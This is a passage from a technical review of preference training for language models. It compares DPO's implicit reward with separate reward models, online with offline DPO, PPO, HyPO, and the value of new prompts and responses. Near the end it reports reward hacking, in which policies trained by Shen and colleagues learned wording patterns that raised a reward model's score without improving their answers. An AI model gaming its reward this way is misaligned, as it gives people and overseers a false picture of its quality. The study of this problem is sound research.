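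ρ_kl(y) = 1[ȳ_k = y_l] − p_l(ȳ_k) − p̄_k(y_l) + Σ_v p̄_k(v) p_l(v)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. p̄_k and p_l are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions, and the last sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%. The last sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3. If "yes" is the winner, its coefficient with itself is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its own reward rises. The coefficient for "sure" is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4, and for "never" it is −0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.2. Raising the reward of "yes" therefore lowers the reward of its synonym "sure" more than that of "never", because the model gave "sure" a higher probability.

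If "no" is the loser, pushing it down gives some probability back, adding 0.2 to "sure" and nothing to "never", so both end up 0.2 lower. The model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" but has learned nothing about "sure" and "never". This is because the step changes only the output weights for "yes" and "no", so the odds between any two other words stay the same.

A theorem in the paper generalises this example. If the hidden representations are fixed and every training response is one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The separate reward model eventually gets right at least every pair that the widest-margin dividing line between the training winners and losers would get right. In longer responses, the winner and the loser give the model different contexts, so their effects need not cancel. A response that means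 the same as the winner can then score lower than one that means the opposite.

The theorem exaggerates the problem, because real training also changes the hidden representations and real responses share many of their tokens. Razin and colleagues therefore trained whole networks in their experiments. They also ruled out two other explanations in a test on Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern persisted when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when the separate reward model averaged the representations at every position instead of using only the last one.

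### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The winning answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the losing ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". The separate reward model and the implicit reward both learned to rank these answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Averaged over four small models, the separate reward model's accuracy stayed at 1, while the implicit reward's fell to about 0.02.

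The implicit reward's accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, as it almost always scored the wrong answer higher. The choice of phrases probably contributed, because half of the losing answers in training began with "My", as did both of the paraphrases that expressed agreement. A scorer that had learned to penalise that opening word would rank those paraphrases last. This fits the token-level explanation, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme figure.

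Razin and colleagues trained scorers from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to see whether the effect occurs with ordinary data. They distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar data. A token-level shift, such as paraphrasing or translation, changes the wording but largely keeps the meaning and kind of task. A domain shift changes the subject, such as from general conversation to mathematics or code.

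One set of scorers was trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the token-level shift, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. For the domain shift, the scorers were tested on mathematics and code. Another set was trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Those scorers were tested on RewardBench's mathematics pairs for the token-level shift, and on conversation and code for the domain shift.

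| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model was more accurate under both token-level shifts. Among the UltraFeedback variants, it led by 11 points on the English paraphrases, 5 on the Spanish translations and 3 on the French. It also led by 11 points on UltraFeedback's own test pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that even familiar test responses express ideas similar to those in the training responses, but in different words.

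The 47-point gap in the mathematics setting should be interpreted more cautiously, because it is surprising that models this small could learn from 1,000 pairs to detect mathematical errors 98.8% of the time. RewardBench's mathematics pairs each contain a human-written solution and a faulty one from a language model, as Lambert and colleagues explain. A scorer can therefore rank them by recognising the author's style, without checking the mathematics. The separate reward model may have learned a stylistic cue from RewardMATH that also worked on RewardBench, while the implicit reward may have learned one that did not.

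When tested on domains they had not been trained on, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate than the separate reward model after training on conversation. After training on mathematics, both were close to chance on average. Both ranked slightly fewer than half of the conversational pairs correctly and beat chance only on code.

Razin and colleagues also tested a scorer that prompts the language model to say whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 71.4% on familiar data, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, much like the separate reward model's. This supports their explanation, because the scorer uses the ordinary output layer but, like the separate reward model, scores the response after processing all of it instead of adding up the probabilities of its tokens.

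### Recognising answers without producing them

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good answers through its implicit reward without learning the harder task of writing them. This counts against another possible explanation, that implicit rewards are less accurate because of this difference in difficulty, known as the generation-verification gap.

The implicit reward depends on how much the policy has changed a response's probability, so a response can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. A policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy can rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one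 at most about 148 times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained scorers based on Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each, using pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%. When asked to write a route for each training and test network, the DPO-trained model produced no valid routes.

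This experiment refutes the idea that an implicit reward must be inaccurate whenever good answers are hard to generate. It is compatible with the claim by Swamy and colleagues that the gap between recognising and generating good answers explains why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. The model in the experiment could recognise valid routes but not write them, so a developer who wanted routes would still have to train it further. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may explain differences between policies.

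The experiment also does not show which scorer needs fewer comparisons, because 1,000 were enough for both. The argument by Swamy and colleagues depends on the answer to that question.

### The conflict over mathematics and code

Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward worse than a separate reward model when the prompts changed, whereas Razin and colleagues found it as good or better when the subject changed. Part of this conflict comes from how the shifts are categorized. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the vocabulary, but the task is still to write a good summary. Under Razin and colleagues' categories, this is closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift, so they too would expect the separate reward model to do better.

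The results for mathematics and code do conflict. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma 2B scorers on RewardBench's reasoning section, which gives the two subjects equal weight. After training on UltraFeedback, the separate reward model was right on 83.0% of pairs and the implicit reward on 71.7%. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset and used samples from the same mathematics and code pairs. Their results for the two subjects average 63.4% for the separate reward model and 78.4% for the implicit reward. The implicit reward's accuracy was fairly similar in both studies, but the separate reward model's differed by about 20 points.

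The most likely reason is the amount of training data. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, training the separate reward model for one epoch and DPO for two, and chose these settings for their accuracy on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five epochs, until both scorers fitted more than 99% of them. A separate reward model has to learn its last layer from scratch, and it may learn little about code from 2,000 pairs of mostly conversational answers. The larger sample probably also included more questions about code and mathematics, which would have made those subjects more familiar.

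Lin's other results suggest the same. After training on HH-RLHF, which has 115,000 records, the separate reward model scored higher on the reasoning section, 70.3% to 65.0%. After training on Chatbot Arena, which has 22,000, it scored lower, 62.0% to 73.6%. But the datasets also differ in content, and neither study varied only the number of pairs.

Scarce data would also explain the studies' different results on familiar pairs. The separate reward model led DPO by 11 points with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but by less than 2 with the larger sample. Shi and colleagues also found that its advantage on familiar data grew as comparisons became scarcer. Having few comparisons therefore seems to help the separate reward model relative to DPO on familiar data, but hurt it on mathematics and code.

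The test pairs may favour the implicit reward. In RewardBench's code section, the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. Everything before the first difference contributes equally to both programs' implicit rewards, so the comparison depends on the faulty tokens and what follows them. A separate reward model has to detect the same small fault in a single summary of the whole program. On RewardMATH, the third domain-shift test for the scorers trained on conversation, the implicit reward and the separate reward model both scored 59%. The implicit reward's lead therefore comes entirely from RewardBench's code pairs and from mathematics pairs in which style can reveal the correct answer.

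### Evidence from 2026

A newer benchmark suggests that a technical subject alone does not give the implicit reward an advantage. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether scorers adapt to the style a user wants. Language models wrote four answers to each question, varying qualities such as formality and length, then rewrote the question to suit each answer. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

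The reward model from the Tülu 3 recipe scored the matching answer higher in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of the recipe's DPO model. Both models have 8 billion parameters and the same underlying network. When all four answers were compared, the reward model scored the best one highest 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The separate reward model also led on mathematics and coding questions, by 59.2% to 54.1%. Zhou and Li had checked those answers for correctness, so the task was to judge style, whereas the task in RewardBench was to find errors. However, the two Tülu models were already published, and their training data may not have matched exactly.

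In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) started a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward from the same Pythia model and trained both on the same comparisons from about 4,700 HH-RLHF prompts. A larger reward model based on Mistral 7B supplied the labels, and its scores were treated as the ground truth. When the policy generated between 2 and 16 responses to a new prompt, the separate reward model identified the best and worst more accurately than the implicit reward at every number tried. This contradicts the DICE comparison, in which the implicit reward was more accurate on the policy's own responses.

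The design favoured the separate reward model in two ways. The true judge was also a reward model of the same form, so its preferences may have been especially easy for a similar model to learn. Zhang and colleagues also list a learning rate for the separate reward model that is ten times the policy's. Both were trained for a single pass, so the policy may simply have learned less.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO's implicit reward generalises worse because it memorises more readily. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the separate reward model's last layer has about 2,000 weights, while the language model's output layer has 103 million. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained both models at the same learning rate. After three passes, DPO had fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on genuine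 comparisons had risen. The separate reward model still performed no better than chance on both. It could probably have memorised the labels eventually, since the rest of its network is just as large, so the test mainly shows that DPO memorises faster. Mistaken labels in an ordinary preference dataset could do similar damage.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on training, using a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Ordinary DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%, according to the Mistral judge. Three rounds of online DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model as ordinary DPO, reached 72.7% with labels from the separate reward model and 66.8% with labels from the implicit reward. As in Lin's test on Gemma 2B, self-labelling beat ordinary DPO, but by much less than labelling with a separate reward model did. Both policies were small, and neither study describes a length penalty,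 so self-labelling might do better with a larger policy or a correction for length.

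## What new responses to already labelled prompts add

If a policy trained on new responses to already labelled prompts beats one trained with ordinary DPO, the difference must come from the new responses, the labels on them or the training method.

### Online and ordinary DPO on the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues used the same training method, DPO, for their ordinary and online runs. Both started from Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written TL;DR summaries. The ordinary runs used human-labelled pairs of summaries. For the online runs, a reward model trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst replaced the human-labelled pairs.

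GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries of 600 other posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

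The new summaries added about 6 points at both sizes. Extra training does not explain this, because the ordinary and online runs took the same number of steps. The gap is smaller than the 10 to 12 points in the test on different fractions of the comparisons, so the evidence that new summaries help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

A round of online DPO improved policies already trained with DPO. The smaller model gained 9.6 points, compared with only 2.5 from a second pass over the human comparisons. The larger model gained 4.5 points, but without a two-pass run for comparison, it is unclear how much of that came from extra training. Its final result was also no better than that of online DPO alone.

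The online policies might have learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences, so Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies without using GPT-4o. This score depended on both how well a policy's probabilities fitted the comparisons and its KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved this score too, though the improvement could have come from either the fit or the KL divergence.

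According to the training details, only the online runs multiplied the policy's raw score for each token by ten before turning the scores into probabilities. This matched the low temperature at which the policy wrote its summaries, a setting that makes a model nearly always pick its most likely words. With the multiplication, the same change in the network's weights has a larger effect on the implicit reward, which could affect training. The adjustment probably doesn't explain the gap, since the tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L used the same settings and brought little or no improvement.

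Another experiment suggests that the benefit depends on where the labelled responses come from. Swamy and colleagues replaced the summaries in TL;DR's comparisons, which come from many models, with pairs that their own starting model had written and GPT-4o had judged. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reached 56.8% and online DPO 58.8%, so the advantage of new responses fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. The labelled pairs already contained the kind of responses the starting model tends to write, and the reward model's labels could only approximate GPT-4o's.

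A round of online DPO on top of the DPO policy still raised the win rate by 8.4 points, to 65.2%. By then DPO had changed the policy, so its summaries no longer resembled the labelled ones. Some of the gain probably came from the extra training, but the two results together suggest that new responses help most when the policy's outputs have drifted from the labelled data.

### PPO and DPO with equal labels

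Ivison and colleagues tested a larger model on a wider range of tasks, but changed the training algorithm as well as the responses. They trained both the policies and the reward models from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2 and already trained to follow instructions. They used five datasets, which were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, Nectar, UltraFeedback and StackExchange, where the judgements come from forum votes. Each had 60,908 records except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465.

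For each dataset, DPO and PPO used the same labels and prompts, so PPO's only extra data were its own responses. (Ivison and colleagues varied the prompts in separate experiments.) The table averages the scores on 11 benchmarks over the five datasets.

| Skill | Before | After DPO | After PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |
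| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 |
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 |

PPO's average was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the overall lead was statistically significant. A later run with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback gave a similar lead, 64.9 to 64.1. The dataset mattered much more, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 on Chatbot Arena to 61.0 on UltraFeedback.

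Much of PPO's advantage came from lowering scores less than DPO did. In coding, DPO lowered the model's score by 1.6 points, while PPO raised it by 1.3. Nearly all of PPO's lead in safety came from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their judgements cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO.

On Nectar, DPO raised the truthfulness score by 11.5 points and PPO by only 3.5. PPO often seems to have changed the model less, whether the change was good or bad. PPO may keep the policy closer to the reference, or these PPO runs may simply have trained less hard. On UltraFeedback, however, PPO gained more than DPO both in truthfulness and on average.

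Reasoning may have improved for a different reason. The PPO models were far more likely to write out intermediate steps for mathematics problems, even when the prompt included no worked example.

### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer a reason why DPO might let a policy drift from the reference model. DPO shares an objective with methods that use a learned reward model. The KL divergence in that objective is an average over the policy's own responses, but the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the labelled responses. If the labelled pairs don't cover what the policy might write, the loss doesn't directly restrain the probabilities of the responses they leave out.

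Suppose a post has three possible summaries, A, B and C, and C is nonsense. The reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time and never C. People prefer A to B in four comparisons out of five. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. But the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A's probability and B's, so a policy that writes A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50% has the same loss.

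The proof by Song and colleagues makes a stronger assumption in DPO's favour, that the implicit reward is nearly right for each response the reference policy writes, and not just that the gaps between these rewards are nearly right. Suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by 0.1. Their probabilities are then 0.905 times what they should be, which leaves 9.5% for C. Because the reference policy never writes C, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy is infinitely bad by the original objective.

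To rule this out, Song and colleagues need a condition they call global coverage. Let C_glo be the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take for any policy π and any response. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

C_glo √ε

C_glo is finite for a real language model, because the model gives every response some probability, but it is too large for the bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible 53-token summaries. At least one of them must have a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less, so C_glo is at least 10²⁴⁹.

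RLHF needs a weaker condition, because it measures the divergence on the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. Moving from the reference policy to the trained one can then raise the average score by at most 2R. The trained policy does at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, whose divergence is zero, so the penalty β · KL cannot exceed that gain:

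KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 2 and β = 0.1, for example, the divergence is at most 40, so the reference policy only has to cover policies within that divergence. RLHF's shortfall has the same form as DPO's, but with C_glo replaced by the largest probability ratio among these policies. This ratio is never larger than C_glo, though Song and colleagues point out that it can still be exponentially large.

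The scores must be limited, because RLHF would also write C if a reward model gave it an unlimited score. Developers often limit scores by clipping or normalising them, whereas the log-probability ratio in DPO has no natural limit. RLHF's advantage in the theorem therefore comes partly from bounded scores and partly from sampling.

Moving toward unlabelled responses can also be good. Song and colleagues give an example in which two features describe each response, with A at (1, 0), B at (½, ½) and C at (0, 1). The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Each response starts with a probability of one third, and people compare only A and B, preferring B 88% of the time. With β = 1, DPO can fit these preferences with weights of −2 and 2. The policy then produces C 87% of the time, B 12% and A 2%.

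Both labelled responses, A and B, have become less likely, and C, which nobody judged, is now the most likely. If C has more of whatever made B better than A, DPO has favoured the best response without training on it. If the features are misleading, DPO has favoured a bad response, and the mistake can't be detected from the labelled pairs.

### New responses without rewards

If the problem is that DPO measures the KL penalty on the wrong responses, new responses should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on some labelled pairs, and the policy generates new responses to prompts from the same dataset. HyPO uses the new responses only to estimate the KL divergence and penalize the policy for making them more likely than they were under the reference policy. It has no reward model, and nobody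 ranks the new responses.

On TL;DR, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with the 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also lowered the KL divergence, from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. The smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its gain in win rate could be partly chance, but the larger model's gain is clear.

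This counts against the view that RLHF's whole advantage comes from learning a reward, because HyPO never learns one separately. Some of the value of new responses evidently comes from controlling how the policy changes. But HyPO still did worse than PPO on the same task, so better control does not seem to provide all the benefits of a reward model.

Careful tuning of DPO might provide some of the same benefit. Swamy and colleagues' ordinary DPO run won 49.7% of its comparisons with the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, more than HyPO did. They spent a lot of time tuning DPO and found that a low learning rate helped significantly, perhaps because it also limits how far the policy moves. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, and because Song and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

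HyPO gave smaller gains in general conversation. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

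### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause. HyPO still performs worse than PPO, which supports this doubt. They also note that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without any reference policy, which would be surprising if staying close to the reference were the main problem.

Their other argument is that online DPO did better than ordinary DPO in their runs despite having the same regularizer. This is less convincing, because DPO's regularizer only acts on the responses in the training data. In online DPO those responses come from the policy, so the regularizer restrains behaviour that ordinary DPO leaves unchecked. We should therefore expect a gap under the coverage argument too.

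RLHF might also benefit from its objective. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that preference training should be judged by a form of win rate, and they class RLHF, but not DPO, as optimising one. This could help explain PPO's lead in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, but it cannot by itself explain the gap on TL;DR, because both policies there were trained with the DPO loss.

Pairing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also have helped the online runs. Those two should usually differ more in quality than two summaries picked at random, so the reward model is less likely to misrank them. The pairs in the human comparisons were not selected this way, and Swamy and colleagues did not test new responses paired at random.

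### Fresh responses on a stronger model

More recent work suggests that generating new responses during training matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its developers had already trained on preferences. In the offline run, this model generated all the responses before training began, while in the online run the current policy generated new ones at every step. Both runs used the same labeller, so labeller quality cannot explain the difference in results.

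An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses to 1,000 prompts from real users, and a program that checked the final answer labelled the responses to mathematics problems. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but replaces the value model with a comparison between each response's score and the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

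| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, policy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and 30 in conversation, and did at least as well as GRPO in both. It worked nearly as well when the policy generating the responses was refreshed every 10 steps instead of every step. With a refresh every 100 steps, it still reached 58.9% in mathematics, but training became unstable in conversation.

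The 30-point gap is probably larger than fresh responses alone would produce. The conversation runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the 1,000 prompts. The offline policy trained on the same responses in every pass, while the online policy trained on new ones, so it had far more responses to learn from as well as fresher ones. By comparison, ordinary DPO on TL;DR made only one or two passes over about 92,900 pairs.

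The labellers also had information that the policy lacked. The answer checker had the correct solutions, and the reward model had been trained on other comparisons. Labelling new responses could therefore add more of that information to the policy's training data.

The reward model also favoured long answers, and the online policies' responses tended to get longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to evaluate, and AlpacaEval 2 applies its own length correction. On Arena-Hard, another conversation benchmark, online DPO led by 12 points, 50.4 to 38.2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

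## What new prompts add

A policy can improve a good deal by training on new responses to prompts that already have labels. Isolating what new prompts add beyond this requires comparing two runs that differ only in their prompts, which few experiments do.

In Li and colleagues' bandit problems, new prompts made a large difference to small neural networks but almost none to linear policies. These results may not carry over to language models.

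### More prompts of the same kind

Swamy and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of new prompts. They first ran online DPO on the posts in TL;DR's comparisons, with the policy writing summaries and a reward model ranking them. They then added the posts from the supervised part of the dataset, whose human-written summaries the starting policy had learned to imitate. The same reward model ranked the policy's own summaries of these posts, so the added posts required no new human labels. This nearly tripled the training data, but the win rate hardly changed across three training runs.

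Tripling the number of prompts should cut ordinary sampling error by about 42%. The win rate barely moved, so there was probably little error left from having too few prompts. This is plausible for TL;DR, where every prompt is a Reddit post and the task is always to summarise it.

Other kinds of prompts might have a different effect. The extra posts had no comparisons, but the policy had already trained on them once. They also resembled the labelled posts, so the policy had no new skill to learn from them. Swamy and colleagues ran the experiment to check whether redundant examples make a good policy easier to find, and the flat win rate is evidence against that idea. They didn't test whether programming prompts would help a policy whose only labelled data are summaries.

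Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used a wider range of prompts. They trained GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on more than 200,000 prompts and tested it repeatedly during training. About 40% of their data was general conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% code, and they drew on the same collection to train the reward model. The reward model's scores rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly at first and only marginally later. Hou and colleagues conclude that adding prompts does not significantly improve the policy.

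However, their design can't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more training. A policy that has used 150,000 prompts has also had three times as many updates as one that has used 50,000. The later prompts may have added nothing useful, or the policy may have reached the limit of what it could learn from this reward model with any prompts. A second run could have repeated the first 50,000 prompts for the same number of updates. If that run had got worse while the original held steady, the later prompts would have been useful.

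### More responses or more prompts

Hou and colleagues also varied the number of responses the policy generated for each prompt, from 1 to 16. They enlarged the batches in proportion, so every run made the same number of updates. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from one to four. The table gives the average accuracy after PPO on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7% before PPO.

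| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5% | 53.6% |

Four responses with the larger reward model worked better than 16 with the smaller one. On AlignBench, which tests how well a model's answers suit people's preferences, increasing the number of responses to 16 significantly lowered the score. In Li and colleagues' terms, a few samples per prompt seem to remove most of the response error, and the reward model's own errors then matter more.

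In one of the experiments, new prompts were clearly more useful than new responses, but the responses were labelled. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions, each marked right or wrong. About 55,000 solutions could cover all 11,000 questions with five solutions each, or an eighth of the questions with 40 each. For a given amount of data, using more questions consistently produced a better reward model, as measured by best-of-N sampling on a mathematics benchmark.

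They therefore advise developers to collect as many prompts as possible for the reward model, and to make them as varied as possible, but to collect only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. One likely reason is that a labelled response to an unfamiliar prompt can correct the reward model where it is most likely to be wrong, while an unlabelled prompt can only train the policy to follow the reward model there, even when it is wrong.

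### Prompts chosen for a benchmark

Ivison and colleagues improved accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, by choosing prompts to suit the test. They trained Tülu 2 13B with PPO on the questions from GSM8K's training set, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score its answers. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% before PPO to 62%.

The new prompts do not account for all 16 points. PPO also improved reasoning when it used only the labelled prompts, and enlarging the reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points. Some of the rest may come from how the PPO models write their answers, since training on word problems could make them write out intermediate steps more often without teaching them any mathematics.

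The conditions were also favourable. The prompts came from the same source as the test, so the policy was trained on the skills the benchmark measures. The reward model was more than five times the policy's size. Weaker reward models gave worse results on prompts unlike their training data, so whether the same prompts help can depend on the reward model.

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the policy's overall performance with a broader mix of prompts. The mix had 60,908 prompts, the same number as UltraFeedback, so it changed the kind of prompts but not the number. The average over their 11 benchmarks hardly depended on which set they used, with results of 62.4 and 62.8. Each extra mathematics problem replaced another prompt, so a gain in one skill could easily have been offset by a loss in another.

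With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the broader mix of prompts lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9. Ordinary DPO on the labelled UltraFeedback pairs reached 64.1 with the same model, so in this case PPO with unlabelled prompts scored 5.2 points lower than DPO without them.

A 7-point drop seems too large for a different balance of topics to explain. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model on unfamiliar prompts, or settings that suited Llama 2 may not have suited Llama 3. Lambert, one of the study's authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful than with Llama 2. Repeated runs with other settings would show whether the prompts caused the drop.

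The same post reports that DPO on a noisy dataset raised the instruction-tuned Llama 2 model's average score by 1.3 points. Switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching to PPO another 1.2. After that, neither a larger reward model nor more reasoning prompts reliably improved the results. In their paper, Ivison and colleagues likewise rank unlabelled prompts last among the four components they studied, behind the preference data, the algorithm and the reward model.

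### Selecting from five million prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had a million prompts for PPO and collected five million more, mostly for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

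Adding all the new prompts left the smaller policy's average on the internal tests unchanged at 37.7. Coding improved by 0.7 points and science and mathematics by 0.5, but the score on tasks unlike the training data fell by 1.5.

The length of the runs may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues compared policies from the first 4,000 steps of training. In that time, a run would need 250 prompts per step to use the original million once, and 1,500 per step to use all six million. If the batches were smaller than 250, the original run would not have run out of fresh prompts, and the extra five million would only have changed the mixture of prompts.

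They attribute this to unreliable rewards on the new prompts. Rewards for code came from programs that tested it. On other tasks, a generative reward model (a language model trained to give judgements as text) compared the policy's response with a reference response and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For mathematics and other reasoning problems, the reference was the correct answer. For tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model chose the best of several responses by the starting model as the reference.

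The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. This is suspiciously high for tasks where the reference was already the best of N earlier responses. If the policy had not improved and the judgements were accurate, each of the N + 1 responses would be equally likely to be the best, so the new one would beat the reference only one time in N + 1, or 20% of the time with N = 4.

Training should raise this figure, but not all of the apparent improvement was real. When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found many were worse than the references. These responses contained patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

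They therefore devised a selection method, called Pre-PPO:

1. Use the smaller policy and the generative reward model to get a score for each new prompt.
2. Normalise the scores within each type of task, because some types generally score higher than others.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, or about 500,000.
4. Add these to the original million prompts and run PPO again.

More training on a prompt is of little use when the policy's response already scores high, because either the response is good or the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. Low-scoring prompts leave the policy room to improve, and it has not yet learned to exploit the reward model on them.

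The selected prompts helped, although the full set had not. On a harder version of the tests, they raised the larger policy's average from 34.0 to 35.1. Science and mathematics improved from 28.0 to 30.8, and tasks unlike the training data from 35.0 to 37.9, while instruction following fell from 36.3 to 35.9. With the smaller policy, the selected prompts made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the policy trained with them kept improving up to step 4,000, while the one trained without them levelled off.

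Shen and colleagues also tried starting PPO on coding and mathematics prompts before introducing the rest. This and the selection together raised the larger policy's average to 35.4. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy, giving it 67.6 against 64.4 for the one trained on the original prompts alone. They didn't assess the selection by itself.

When Shen and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance fell noticeably. They suggest that good training prompts are scarce.

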